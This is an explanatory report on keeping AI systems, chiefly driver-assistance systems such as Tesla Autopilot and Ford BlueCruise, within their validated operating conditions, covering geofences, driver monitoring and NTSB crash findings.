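# Keeping AI systems within the conditions they were validated for

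## What it means to use a system outside its validated conditions

An AI system's validated conditions are the circumstances for which there is test evidence that it works acceptably. For a driver-assistance system, they may be certain roads, speeds and weather; for a program that reads medical scans, a type of scanner and a group of patients. Makers and regulators try to keep use within those conditions through measures such as maps of permitted roads, cameras that monitor the driver, software that flags unfamiliar inputs, labels on medical devices and contract terms for general-purpose models. All of these measures have gaps. People use systems outside their validated conditions on purpose, by accident and often without noticing, and when someone gets hurt, courts and legislatures have to decide who is responsible.

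Test evidence has limits because a test is a sample. An engineer drives a system over some roads, counts the failures, and infers that later drives on roads of that kind will go about as well. The inference holds only as far as the later drives resemble the earlier ones. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the framework for managing AI risk from NIST, the US standards institute, uses an international standard's definition of validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". The framework also calls for accuracy figures to come with test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. Developers often assume more than their tests support. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reports that they commonly assume the data a system meets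 in operation will follow the same distribution as the data from training and testing. A system may still work well outside the tested conditions, but nobody has checked, and the failure rate from the tests doesn't show how often it will fail there.

In a fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, the driver was using Tesla's Autopilot outside the conditions it was designed for. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and Tesla intended it for limited-access highways, which have no crossing traffic. The five-mile stretch of road in Delray Beach had about 34 intersections and private driveways, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020). A truck moved into the car's path, Autopilot did not register it as a threat, and the driver, who was not watching the road, died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said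 one contributing cause was Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was built for. A very similar crash in Williston, Florida, had killed another Tesla driver in 2016. No number of trouble-free miles on limited-access highways would have tested for this hazard, because trucks do not drive across them.

### Domain, purpose, misuse and unfamiliar data

An automated system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the specified set of conditions in which it should function. The term comes from the car industry. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the standard definition, which covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. In an example from the automotive standards body ASAM, the ODD of a motorway driving system might be limited to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions.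 All the conditions have to hold at once. EVKX's *Operational Design Domain* (2026) points out that a car can be inside its mapped service area but outside its ODD because visibility has dropped or a sensor has got dirty.

An ODD states the conditions a system is designed for, which can be broader than the conditions it has been tested in. Only the tested part is validated. Experts usually write the ODD early in development, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) finds that it is often incomplete. The permitted range of a single quantity, such as speed, may be easy to state, but how quantities depend on one another can be almost impossible to define in advance, for instance when weather is involved. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues,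 2026) raises the deeper difficulty that an ODD requires engineers to specify operating conditions, while they mostly turn to machine learning for tasks whose conditions they cannot fully specify.

A system's intended purpose is also written down, but it describes what the system is for. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines it by what the provider states in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the sales material. The provider is the party that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. Because sales material counts, a provider that advertises broader uses than its manual describes has declared those uses too. The instructions are addressed to the deployer, the party that uses the system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes.

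Foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose in a way the maker could reasonably have expected. Identifying it requires a judgement about users, based on what is known of their behaviour, and cannot be done just by consulting a document or measuring the system. Sometimes a good deal is known. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a survey of people who owned cars with driver assistance from three manufacturers. Depending on the manufacturer, between 12% and 52% were comfortable treating a system that needs constant supervision as fully self-driving. A maker with those figures would struggle to argue that it could not have expected inattentive drivers, and both courts and statutes give weight to whether misuse was foreseeable.

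An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which a model was trained and tested. This is a property of the data, and it can arise without anyone having done anything wrong. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector built for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the ODD, but the model has too few examples to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the training set covers properly, because its developers tuned the training for the best overall score.

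A model can do well on inputs unlike any it has seen and fail on ordinary ones, so Dario and colleagues describe unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error. They use a separate term, out-of-model-scope, for inputs on which a particular model cannot perform acceptably, however close those inputs are to its training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a possible example in an aircraft's runway detector, where the image is normal and the output confident but the features the model normally relies on are missing from its internal representation.

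### Level 2 and the supervising driver

In some cars with driving automation, the human driver is part of what makes the system safe. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and the important division here is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, responds to hazards and takes over when the automation fails. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a plain test for the levels below 3: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. According to the standards body ANSI, Level 3 requires someone to be ready to take over on request, Level 4 does not, and Level 5 has no limiting conditions.

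The levels describe the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does. Under the standard (iTeh Standards, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*), a driver who ignores the road is still the driver and is neglecting that role. The levels also apply to features rather than vehicles, so one car can offer several levels. These distinctions are a lot for buyers to keep track of. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scheme and found a gap between the clarity it provides and what those people understand, though they add that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

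In the summary chart that SAE (2021) publishes for general readers, Level 3 and Level 4 features "will not operate unless all required conditions are met". The chart includes no such statement for Level 2. The reasoning is that a supervising human can make up for many of the system's limitations, so a maker can offer a Level 2 system across a broad road network. Evidence that a Level 2 system is safe is therefore evidence about the system and an attentive driver together. It no longer applies without an attentive driver, even on a road that the system's engineers know well.

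### Four ways of leaving

A user may turn a system on outside its validated conditions, with or without knowing it. The standard example is the Delray Beach crash, in which the driver activated the system on a road outside those conditions and the car allowed it. In such cases, the system would have stayed within the conditions it was tested in if the user had decided differently when turning it on.

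In other cases the conditions change without any decision by the user. A Level 3 system for traffic jams leaves its ODD when the traffic clears. Rain can get heavier than the designers allowed for, or a camera mounting can work loose over the years and blur the pictures. Conditions can also change in ways the written ODD doesn't cover. In March 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E on BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, ran into two stationary cars in a work zone in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. The work zone had narrowed lanes, limited shoulders and a reduced speed limit of 45 mph. Even so, the NTSB found that the road remained within BlueCruise's geographic domain, and hands-free driving stayed available. The work zone had made driving harder without breaking any listed condition, which suggests that the list was too coarse.

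The user may also stop doing the part assigned to them. A week or so before the Philadelphia crash, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda on an interstate in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only on roads Ford has approved, and this was one of them. The Ford driver was busy with the car's screen and had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The car was going about 75 mph, and above 65 mph Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles, because it might brake for a sign or a bridge. The NTSB thought the situation was probably beyond the car's automatic emergency braking as well, so avoiding the crash depended on the driver.

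This kind of departure is the hardest to blame on individuals, because people are generally bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB cites decades of research showing this. Improving the system can make supervision worse. In one study the NTSB cites, a newer system that could steer for longer without a break led drivers to do other things considerably more than an older system from the same manufacturer did.

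A system can also leave its validated conditions when someone uses it for a new purpose. In *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (2025), an article carried by CEE Legal Matters, the legal journalist Luca Bertuzzi gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company screens CVs with it anyway. The software is unchanged, and because a CV is ordinary text, a detector for unusual inputs may not flag it. But evidence that an assistant summarises documents well does not show that it ranks applicants fairly. General-purpose models make such changes of purpose easy to make and hard to define, because their makers never specified most of their uses. Bertuzzi remarks that the idea of an intended purpose fits these models awkwardly.

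Real cases combine these. The driver in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone, and was driving about 27 mph over the speed limit in a work zone.

### What each kind of enforcement needs

Methods of keeping a system within its validated conditions range roughly in strength from those that rely entirely on the user to those that can take the system away.

Instructions and warnings rank lowest. They work only if the writer knows in advance what the limits are and which mistakes people will make, and if the reader cooperates. In practice, both requirements go unmet. Ford's manual did not specifically state that above 65 mph the cruise control will not slow for stationary vehicles. But a better manual would probably not have saved anyone in these crashes, because the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either Ford crash or in any of its earlier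 Level 2 investigations. Warnings during the drive work little better. In one study on real roads, drivers using systems that require hands on the wheel got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. The NTSB concluded that directives and warnings have limited effect, and that a design that keeps the driver involved is the stronger approach.

An activation limit is a check built into the product that stops a function from starting or continuing when set conditions are not met. It needs current information, such as which road the car is on, and control over whether the function runs. BlueCruise's hands-free mode has a location-based limit, called a geofence. The NTSB approves of it because it does not depend on the driver's compliance. However, such a limit enforces only the conditions on its list, and nothing in the Philadelphia work zone triggered it. It also covers only the function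 it is attached to. BlueCruise's other mode, which requires hands on the wheel, works on most roads with suitable lane markings and at up to 113 mph.

A run-time monitor checks during operation whether the system is still within its validated conditions, so it can catch changes that nobody could have foreseen when the system was switched on. It needs much more information than a geofence does, including live evidence about weather, lane markings, sensors and sometimes the driver's eyes, and it must detect trouble early enough for a response. It also needs a safe fallback, because without one it can only give a warning. Under guidance from the University of York, a maker should be able to show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human driver or by bringing itself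 to a condition of minimum risk.

How much the fallback can do depends on the level of automation. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop by itself. A Level 3 system prompts the driver to take over and can keep driving for at least several seconds in the meantime. At Level 2, the driver must take over immediately, even if their attention has just lapsed.

Contract terms backed by sanctions can cover more than any of these, because they can restrict what a system is used for. A map or a camera cannot establish that a company is using an assistant to choose whom to interview, but the provider can forbid that use in its terms. Bertuzzi reports that some providers of general-purpose systems already exclude high-risk uses in their policies, partly to reduce their own regulatory exposure. Such a term is only an instruction unless the provider can find out who is using the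 system and for what, and can impose a penalty the user would mind, such as closing the account or claiming damages.

Contracts rank first in this order because of what they can take away, but they are also the slowest of the four. A provider normally learns of a breach after the use has begun, which may be soon enough for a hiring tool that runs for months. It would have been too late in the Delray Beach crash, where the driver switched on automatic steering about ten seconds before the impact, going by the timings in Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020).

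## Geofences and other activation limits in driver-assistance systems

A geofence can stop automatic steering from turning on, so it can help even when a crash would otherwise follow within seconds of activation. The car's software identifies the road the car is on and keeps the function off if that road is not on the manufacturer's approved list. Ford and General Motors limit their hands-free systems this way. Tesla has largely left the choice of road to the driver, and the two approaches have been in dispute since a fatal crash in 2016.

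### Inside Ford's geofence

The software first has to locate the car. A satellite fix can be off by several metres, enough to place a car on a motorway when it is on the service road alongside. Navigation software therefore compares the car's recent path and heading with the roads on a stored map and picks the best fit, a step called map matching. The Mustang Mach-E, the model in both of the fatal Ford crashes of 2024, combines satellite positioning with a detailed map from an outside supplier. According to the NTSB's 2026 report on those crashes, the map records each road's identity and geometry, its traffic signs, and large structures such as overpasses.

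Ford calls the roads it has approved for hands-free driving Blue Zones. A Blue Zone must be a limited-access highway, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps. Its lanes can't be too narrow or too wide, and its bends can't be too tight. Even with these limits, Ford says its BlueCruise system operates on 97% of the highways in the United States and Canada that have no intersections or traffic signals, according to a Reuters report (Shepardson, 2026).

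Even in a Blue Zone, BlueCruise requires several live checks before it can start. The forward camera must detect lane markings on both sides, and the car must be centred in its lane. A second camera, on the steering column, must show the driver looking ahead, and the driver must be applying some force to the wheel. The driver can then engage BlueCruise and, in a Blue Zone, let go of the wheel. The live checks can catch some changes to the road since Ford mapped it, such as worn paint.

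The live checks continue while the system is on, except that hands-free mode needs force on the wheel only at the start. When a condition fails, the system may drop to a lesser mode without switching off. For example, it switches from hands-free to hands-required mode if the driver accelerates past 80 mph. Ford's data from the trip that ended in the San Antonio crash suggest that such changes are routine. In about ten minutes, the car moved several times between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice it went from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed an alert, and each time the driver put some force on the wheel within two seconds.

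The two modes have very different limits:

| | Hands-free mode | Hands-required mode |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Blue Zones only | No restriction by type of road |
| Maximum cruise speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |
| Check on the driver | Direction of gaze | Direction of gaze and force on the wheel |

The geofence does not apply to hands-required mode, though the mode still needs a wide enough lane and gentle enough bends. A driver with hands on the wheel may take over faster, which is an argument for looser limits on where the mode works, but not a good one for allowing 113 mph. The NTSB called that speed clearly excessive because it is well above what automatic emergency braking can handle, even under a forthcoming US standard.

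Ford also uses activation limits for commercial reasons. An owner without a BlueCruise subscription cannot use hands-free mode on any road, but keeps adaptive cruise control and lane centring.

### Three crashes on Autopilot

Joshua Brown was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot at 74 mph on US-27A near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016, when a truck turned left across the road in front of him. Neither he nor the car braked, and he died in the collision. The road has four lanes and a grass median, but also junctions and private driveways. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autopilot on highways and limited-access roads, but the software did not restrict activation by road type. The NTSB listed its activation limits as seat belt use, speed and the presence of a vehicle ahead. Brown had also been able to use Autopilot on parts of State Road 24, an undivided road.

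The NTSB noted that such systems could already determine whether a route was suitable for them. Autopilot used satellite positioning, commercial road data and speed signs read by its camera to identify the type of road. After the crash, Tesla began using road type to adjust how soon a driver with no hands on the wheel got an alert, which was a milder measure than a geofence. Drivers could still turn Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough. BloombergNEF quotes Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, as saying that in the crash "Tesla's system worked as designed", and that the design had given the driver far too much leeway.

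The NTSB investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but it cannot force anyone to follow them. After the Williston crash, it made two recommendations on activation limits. It asked six makers (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to add safeguards that restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for (H-17-41). It also asked the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to develop a method of verifying that makers had done so (H-17-38).

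A geofence can keep a driver-assistance system off roads where its maker expects it to fail, but it does not prevent failures on the roads where the system is allowed. On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot was in a fatal crash on US-101 in Mountain View, California. US-101 is a freeway, the kind of road Tesla intended for Autopilot, so restricting the system to such roads would not have prevented the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* describes how Autopilot steered the car out of its lane into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp, where it hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, did not respond. The NTSB attributed the crash to the system's limitations and the driver's distraction, and criticised how Tesla monitored driver engagement.

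The crash in Delray Beach on March 1, 2019, was more like the one in Williston. The car was going 69 mph when a truck pulled out of a farm's access road and crossed in front of it at about 11 mph. Automatic steering had been on for about ten seconds. According to Associated Press' *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*, the car detected no pressure on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, which Tesla told the NTSB was too short to trigger a warning.

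A driver-monitoring system can respond only after it detects inattention, and in this crash it hardly had time to do so. A limit based on road type would not have needed to observe the driver. Such a geofence might still not have saved him, because the truck driver had failed to yield and an inattentive person can crash without automation too. But the NTSB traced the inattention to overreliance on the system, and with a geofence the driver would have had no automatic steering to rely on. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* also lists NHTSA's failure to develop a method of verifying safeguards among the contributing causes, an unusual instance of the board blaming another federal agency.

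### The regulator's objections

After investigating the Mountain View crash, the NTSB also recommended that NHTSA evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations, the foreseeability of misuse and drivers' ability to use it outside its intended domain together posed an unreasonable risk, and enforce a remedy if they did (H-20-2).

NHTSA (2020) replied in a June letter asking the NTSB to close both H-20-2 and H-17-38. The agency said it had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted. It called the goal of verifying safeguards "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" because design conditions have many dimensions, including road type, speed, weather, light and traffic, and because systems differ a great deal between makers and can change overnight through a software update. It also pointed out that American makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards,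 which the law requires to be objective and practicable. Its main argument was that a Level 2 system relies on an attentive driver to manage these conditions, which is what separates it from real automated driving.

The agency noted that if a geofence limits a function to mapped public roads, engineers cannot switch it on at a test track, so they cannot safely test how the car behaves at speed or in difficult situations.

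Activation limits are an obstacle to testing, though the manufacturer can help testers get round them. In November 2024 Ford simulated active driver monitoring in a stationary Mach-E so that NTSB investigators could examine it. The investigators needed Ford's help and tools that are not on sale, which a regulator testing cars as customers receive them might not have.

NHTSA's broader argument is weaker because the agency addressed a harder problem than the one the NTSB raised. It saw no practical way to develop one method for every system and condition, but it could have started with road type. If a manual restricts a system to limited-access highways, a tester can drive to a road with junctions and try to turn it on. Weather and traffic limits are much harder to test, but the Williston and Delray Beach drivers were on the wrong type of road.

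The NTSB closed neither recommendation. By March 2023 it had graded the response to H-17-38 "Open—Unacceptable Response" (NTSB, 2023). The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, still lists H-17-38 as open but gives no grade.

Recommendation H-20-2 is also open, but the NTSB rates NHTSA's response as acceptable. NHTSA had changed its stance by then. In August 2021 it opened an investigation of 765,000 Teslas after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and in December 2023 Tesla agreed to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards to Autopilot.

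Recommendation H-17-41, addressed to the carmakers, is rated "Open – Acceptable Action". The rating covers six companies together, so it is a poor guide to how any one of them has responded. Tesla had been the holdout. The board's new chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained in a letter to Elon Musk that Tesla had not responded in four years (Krisher 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*). A companion recommendation, which asked two industry associations to tell their members about safeguards that limit when driver-assistance systems can be used, closed in September 2024, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

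### Leaving the road to the driver

In 2026 the NTSB compared its Ford cases with its earlier Tesla cases and found that manufacturers still differ in how they limit Level 2 systems to suitable roads. Some build the restriction into the system, while others rely on the driver to follow it.

Like Ford, General Motors geofences its hands-free system. Super Cruise, which appeared in the 2018 Cadillac CT6, works hands-free only on roads GM has mapped. Ford's Blue Zones are all limited-access highways, but in 2022 GM began adding undivided highways, which can have crossing traffic. How restrictive a geofence is therefore depends on which roads the maker includes.

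Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also a Level 2 system, but Tesla offers it for city streets as well as highways, so limiting it by road type would exclude little. Autopilot has the older problem that its software allows use outside the domain described in its manual.

Tesla holds that the driver of a supervised system judges where it is suitable to use. It specifies in its manuals where Autopilot is meant to be used, and it tells owners that they must be ready to intervene at all times. NHTSA's 2020 letter relied on much the same view of the driver's role. This view has some merit, because a driver can see a flooded lane or a child's ball in the road, which no map will show, and nobody can list every unsuitable condition in advance.

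Relying on drivers to keep a system within its limits works only if they know those limits and respect them. After the Williston crash, the NTSB concluded that the driver either did not know the manual's guidance or did not follow it. It also argued that design domains matter as much at Level 2 as at higher levels, because Level 2 systems have more limitations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, had already told NHTSA in 2016 that driving automation should enforce its own domain rather than rely on users to do it.

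A driver-assistance system can use both a geofence and the driver's judgment. With BlueCruise, the driver still has to judge whether conditions within a Blue Zone are suitable, but the geofence removes the decision about the type of road. The manufacturer can make that decision better than the driver because the manufacturer knows what the system cannot detect.

Outside the United States, a maker can seek approval for a Level 2 system under UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024. The regulation calls these products driver control assistance systems. It requires the maker to declare each system's boundaries, the measurable limits within which it is designed to assist. When the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must notify the driver and end the affected assistance in a way the driver can control. This relieves the driver of some of the burden of keeping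 the system within its limits. But the maker still chooses most of the boundaries, and the system can react only to those it can detect.

### A permitted road in Philadelphia

In March 2024, a Mach-E with an impaired driver crashed in Philadelphia while in hands-free mode on Interstate 95, a road on the geofence's approved list. The car was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone.

The geofence worked as Ford designed it. The roadworks had narrowed the standard 12-foot lanes by only a foot, which Ford's limits allow, the temporary curve was gentle enough, and the lane markings were clear. Closed or narrowed lanes typically end hands-free driving, but a work zone or a reduced speed limit alone does not. The only speed condition was the 80 mph ceiling, which is the same inside and outside work zones.

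The car had entered hands-free mode at 78 mph, 86 seconds before the impact. Based on its recorded speeds, it was then more than a mile and a half from the crash site. The 45 mph signs, posted at four points, began about a mile before the site, so the car passed all of them with hands-free mode on.

Ford did have a feature that could have responded to the signs. Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control adjusts the cruise speed to the posted limit, which it takes from the map and from signs the camera reads. The driver can choose a tolerance of up to 20 mph above the limit, and BlueCruise works whether or not the feature is on. The car does not record the feature's status, so the NTSB had to infer it. At the loosest setting, the feature would have held the car to 65 mph, 20 over the posted limit of 45. The car was going faster than that, so the feature was presumably off.

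Turning the feature on would not have helped much with a 20 mph tolerance, which would have allowed 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. A car at 65 mph has about four-fifths of the kinetic energy it has at 72 mph, and at 45 mph it has less than two-fifths. The NTSB thought that at the posted limit, the collision warning and automatic braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. It concluded that the 20 mph tolerance would have cancelled the feature's usual safety benefit.

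The inference also assumes that the camera read the new speed limit signs. Ford's map was the latest available to it, but the map still gave the old limit of 55 mph. If the camera had missed the signs and the feature had used the map, the cap would have been 75 mph, above the speed at which the car crashed. The NTSB thought this unlikely because the signs were clearly visible and Ford gives the camera priority when the two disagree.

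The NTSB still called Ford's geofence beneficial after the investigation, and noted that it met a recommendation the board had made to other makers years before. It also listed what Ford had left open:

- Drivers can turn off automatic emergency braking and go on using BlueCruise, although neither driver in the 2024 crashes had done so.
- BlueCruise does not require the speed-assistance feature.
- That feature allows speeds up to 20 mph over the limit.
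- Hands-free mode remains available in work zones with reduced speed limits.

Most of these gaps are activation limits that Ford could have set but did not. In Recommendation H-26-6, the NTSB asks Ford to change new vehicles so that BlueCruise requires automatic emergency braking and its speed tolerance accounts for the system's capabilities and the complexity of the traffic and road. That recommendation does not cover barring hands-free driving in work zones or geofencing the hands-required mode, even though the NTSB thought that mode could be used on unsuitable roads. In Recommendation H-26-1, the NTSB asks the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can do. The department's existing policy on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5.

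### Old maps and lost usefulness

The Philadelphia case supports a common objection to geofences, that maps go out of date. Even a detailed survey of a highway will miss roadworks that begin the following month. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. A new motorway missing from the list only means that the driver has to steer for a while, but if a listed road has become more dangerous, the system may stay available when it should not.

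Live checks are the usual answer to the second case, and they catch some changes. A closed lane, for example, will normally end hands-free mode. In Philadelphia the relevant change was to the speed limit, but hands-free mode did not depend on the speed limit, so a more up-to-date map would not have changed the geofence either. The NTSB proposes using the information the car already has, by making speed assistance a condition of BlueCruise and tightening its tolerance.

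The other common objection is that a geofence makes the product less useful. Ford's coverage figure suggests that the loss is small on highways without junctions. The loss is much larger for drivers who want help on ordinary main roads, and researchers have partly measured how many do.

IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019) reports a field study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab. Volunteers spent four weeks in either a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control or a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. Volvo updated the S90's software during the study, so the researchers reported results separately for drivers before and after the update. After the update, drivers used Pilot Assist for 20% of their miles on interstates and other freeways, up from 11% before it, and for 11% of their miles on other main roads. The Evoque's drivers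 used adaptive cruise control for 40% of their freeway miles and 7% of their miles on other main roads.

Most drivers used the systems mainly where the makers intended, but a few did not. One S90 driver used Pilot Assist for 30% of miles on main roads other than freeways, and one Evoque driver used cruise control for 41%. A geofence would affect these drivers most. Some may have thought they were following the instructions, because manuals often said only that a system was for "highway use", which might or might not include a fast road with junctions.

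The study is old and covers two models, and cars have changed a great deal since. Better evidence should come from the crash reports that makers must file with NHTSA when a Level 2 system was in use, which include a field for the system's ODD status. But the June 2025 version of NHTSA's reporting order lets makers claim confidentiality for that field, the software version and the crash description, which Consumer Reports objects to in *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026). When makers do so, the public cannot tell how many crashes happened outside the ODD.

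The reports are probably also incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. One of Ford's driving-data programs records continuously only on Blue Zone roads, so it cannot show how drivers use hands-required mode elsewhere. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to record, among other things, each time the system refuses to activate. Researchers could use those records to start counting how often an activation limit stops a driver from turning the system on.

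### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

If these systems made driving safer, a geofence would take a safety feature away from drivers on roads outside it.

In January 2017, NHTSA closed its investigation of the Williston crash without finding a defect. It reported that Teslas' rate of airbag-deployment crashes had fallen by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. But only about a third of the cars had driven any distance before Autopilot was installed, so the comparison had little data from before installation. A later critique, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, disputes the figure.

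Studies of other makes have found little added benefit from partial automation. IIHS (2024) summarises research by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), on insurance claims for Nissan and BMW vehicles. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles and property. Adding adaptive cruise control, or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which includes lane centring, brought no further reduction. In BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, collision warning and automatic braking were associated with 13% fewer such claims, or 25% fewer if the car also had adaptive cruise control. Adding BMW's partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction.

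Insurance claims don't show whether partial automation was on or what type of road the crash happened on, so thousands of car-park scrapes could hide a benefit on limited-access highways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police crash records from 17 states for 2013 to 2022. She looked only at the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent, and separated limited-access highways from other roads.

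Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 54% fewer for those with automatic braking and adaptive cruise control but no lane centring. The automation probably wasn't responsible for the apparent benefit, which was the same on slow roads as on fast ones. Drivers mostly use the automation on fast roads, and below 37 mph ProPILOT Assist centres the car in its lane only when there is another vehicle to follow. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the result. Cicchino identified better headlights as a likely explanation, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist more often had them and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. For the BMWs, she could study only crashes in which a car left its lane, and she found no significant effect on either type of road.

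The cars in the study are between five and eleven years old, and newer systems may do better. A system might also prevent some crashes by keeping steadier following distances and cause about as many through driver inattention, which would look like no effect. Still, there is little evidence that a geofence leads to more deaths by keeping drivers from using the technology. IIHS president David Harkey compares partial automation to power windows and heated seats. If he is right, drivers who can't use it on roads outside the geofence lose mostly convenience.

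## Monitoring whether the driver is supervising

A car's Level 2 system is outside its validated conditions if the driver is not watching the road, even on an approved road in good weather. The system can recognise and respond to only some of the events it will meet, and the maker leaves the rest to the driver.

Looking away usually doesn't lead to a crash, because the automation can handle most situations it encounters. The danger is that a situation it can't handle arises while the driver isn't watching. The NTSB thinks experience can make this more likely, because drivers who repeatedly see the system manage a straight road with little traffic learn to stop watching there.

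No sensor measures attention directly, so carmakers measure things that usually go with it, either the force of the driver's hands on the wheel or the direction of the driver's eyes.

### Hands on the wheel

A torque sensor in the steering measures the twisting force the driver applies. If it registers none for a set time, the car displays a reminder, and if the driver still doesn't respond, the warnings get stronger. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the first reminder appears after 15 seconds.

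Some systems end the sequence with a lockout, which stops the driver from turning the system back on. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes the lockout in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, which relied on torque alone. The first reminder was an icon on the central display, with a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, the car gave a series of louder and more prominent alarms. As a last resort, Autopilot slowed the car to a stop, switched off and stayed unavailable for the rest of the trip.

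The steering-wheel sensor measures force, so it can miss hands that are resting on the wheel. In a study that IIHS reported, about half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. A more dangerous error is to treat a driver as attentive because they nudged the wheel, which they can do without looking up. A system with this kind of monitor can also stay on when the sensor registers very little force. On the trip that ended in the 2016 Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the sensor registered force for 25 seconds of that time.

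The NTSB responded by asking six carmakers to find a better way to tell whether the driver is engaged. It rates five of their responses as acceptable and one as unacceptable.

### Eyes on the road

A camera provides more direct evidence. In the Mustang Mach-E, software uses camera images to estimate the driver's head position and gaze direction. It then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument cluster, the centre screen or a side window, and counts the driver as attentive only if that zone is the windshield.

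Ford's system treats a driver as distracted after more than 5 continuous seconds of looking away from the road. If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster, a visual alert appears there, and the system adds a chime 3 seconds later if the driver still hasn't looked up. A driver looking anywhere else gets the visual alert and the chime together. The system then escalates to a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes the car. In normal use, looking at the windshield for 0.2 seconds resets the timer.

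Gaze is still only a proxy for attention. Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people use automation, says that once a system takes over the steering, the driver's brain has little left to do. She told reporters that even with both eyes on the road, "you can be a million miles away in your head" (Fortune, 2024).

Ford's camera system also doesn't check for drowsiness or impairment. Ford's separate drowsiness feature relies on detecting variation in the driver's steering, so it can't operate while the car is steering itself.

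### The last half-minute in San Antonio

The driver in the San Antonio crash was following directions to a charging station on the car's centre screen. At nearly 75 mph, the car was covering about 110 feet a second. The camera's module recorded where he looked during the last five seconds:

| Time before impact | Looking at | Duration | Ford's timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Screen | 1.4 s | Reaches at least 1.4 s |
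| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s | Resets |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Screen | 1.6 s | Reaches 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s | Resets |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Screen | 1.0 s | Reaches 1.0 s |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 0.2 s | Resets |

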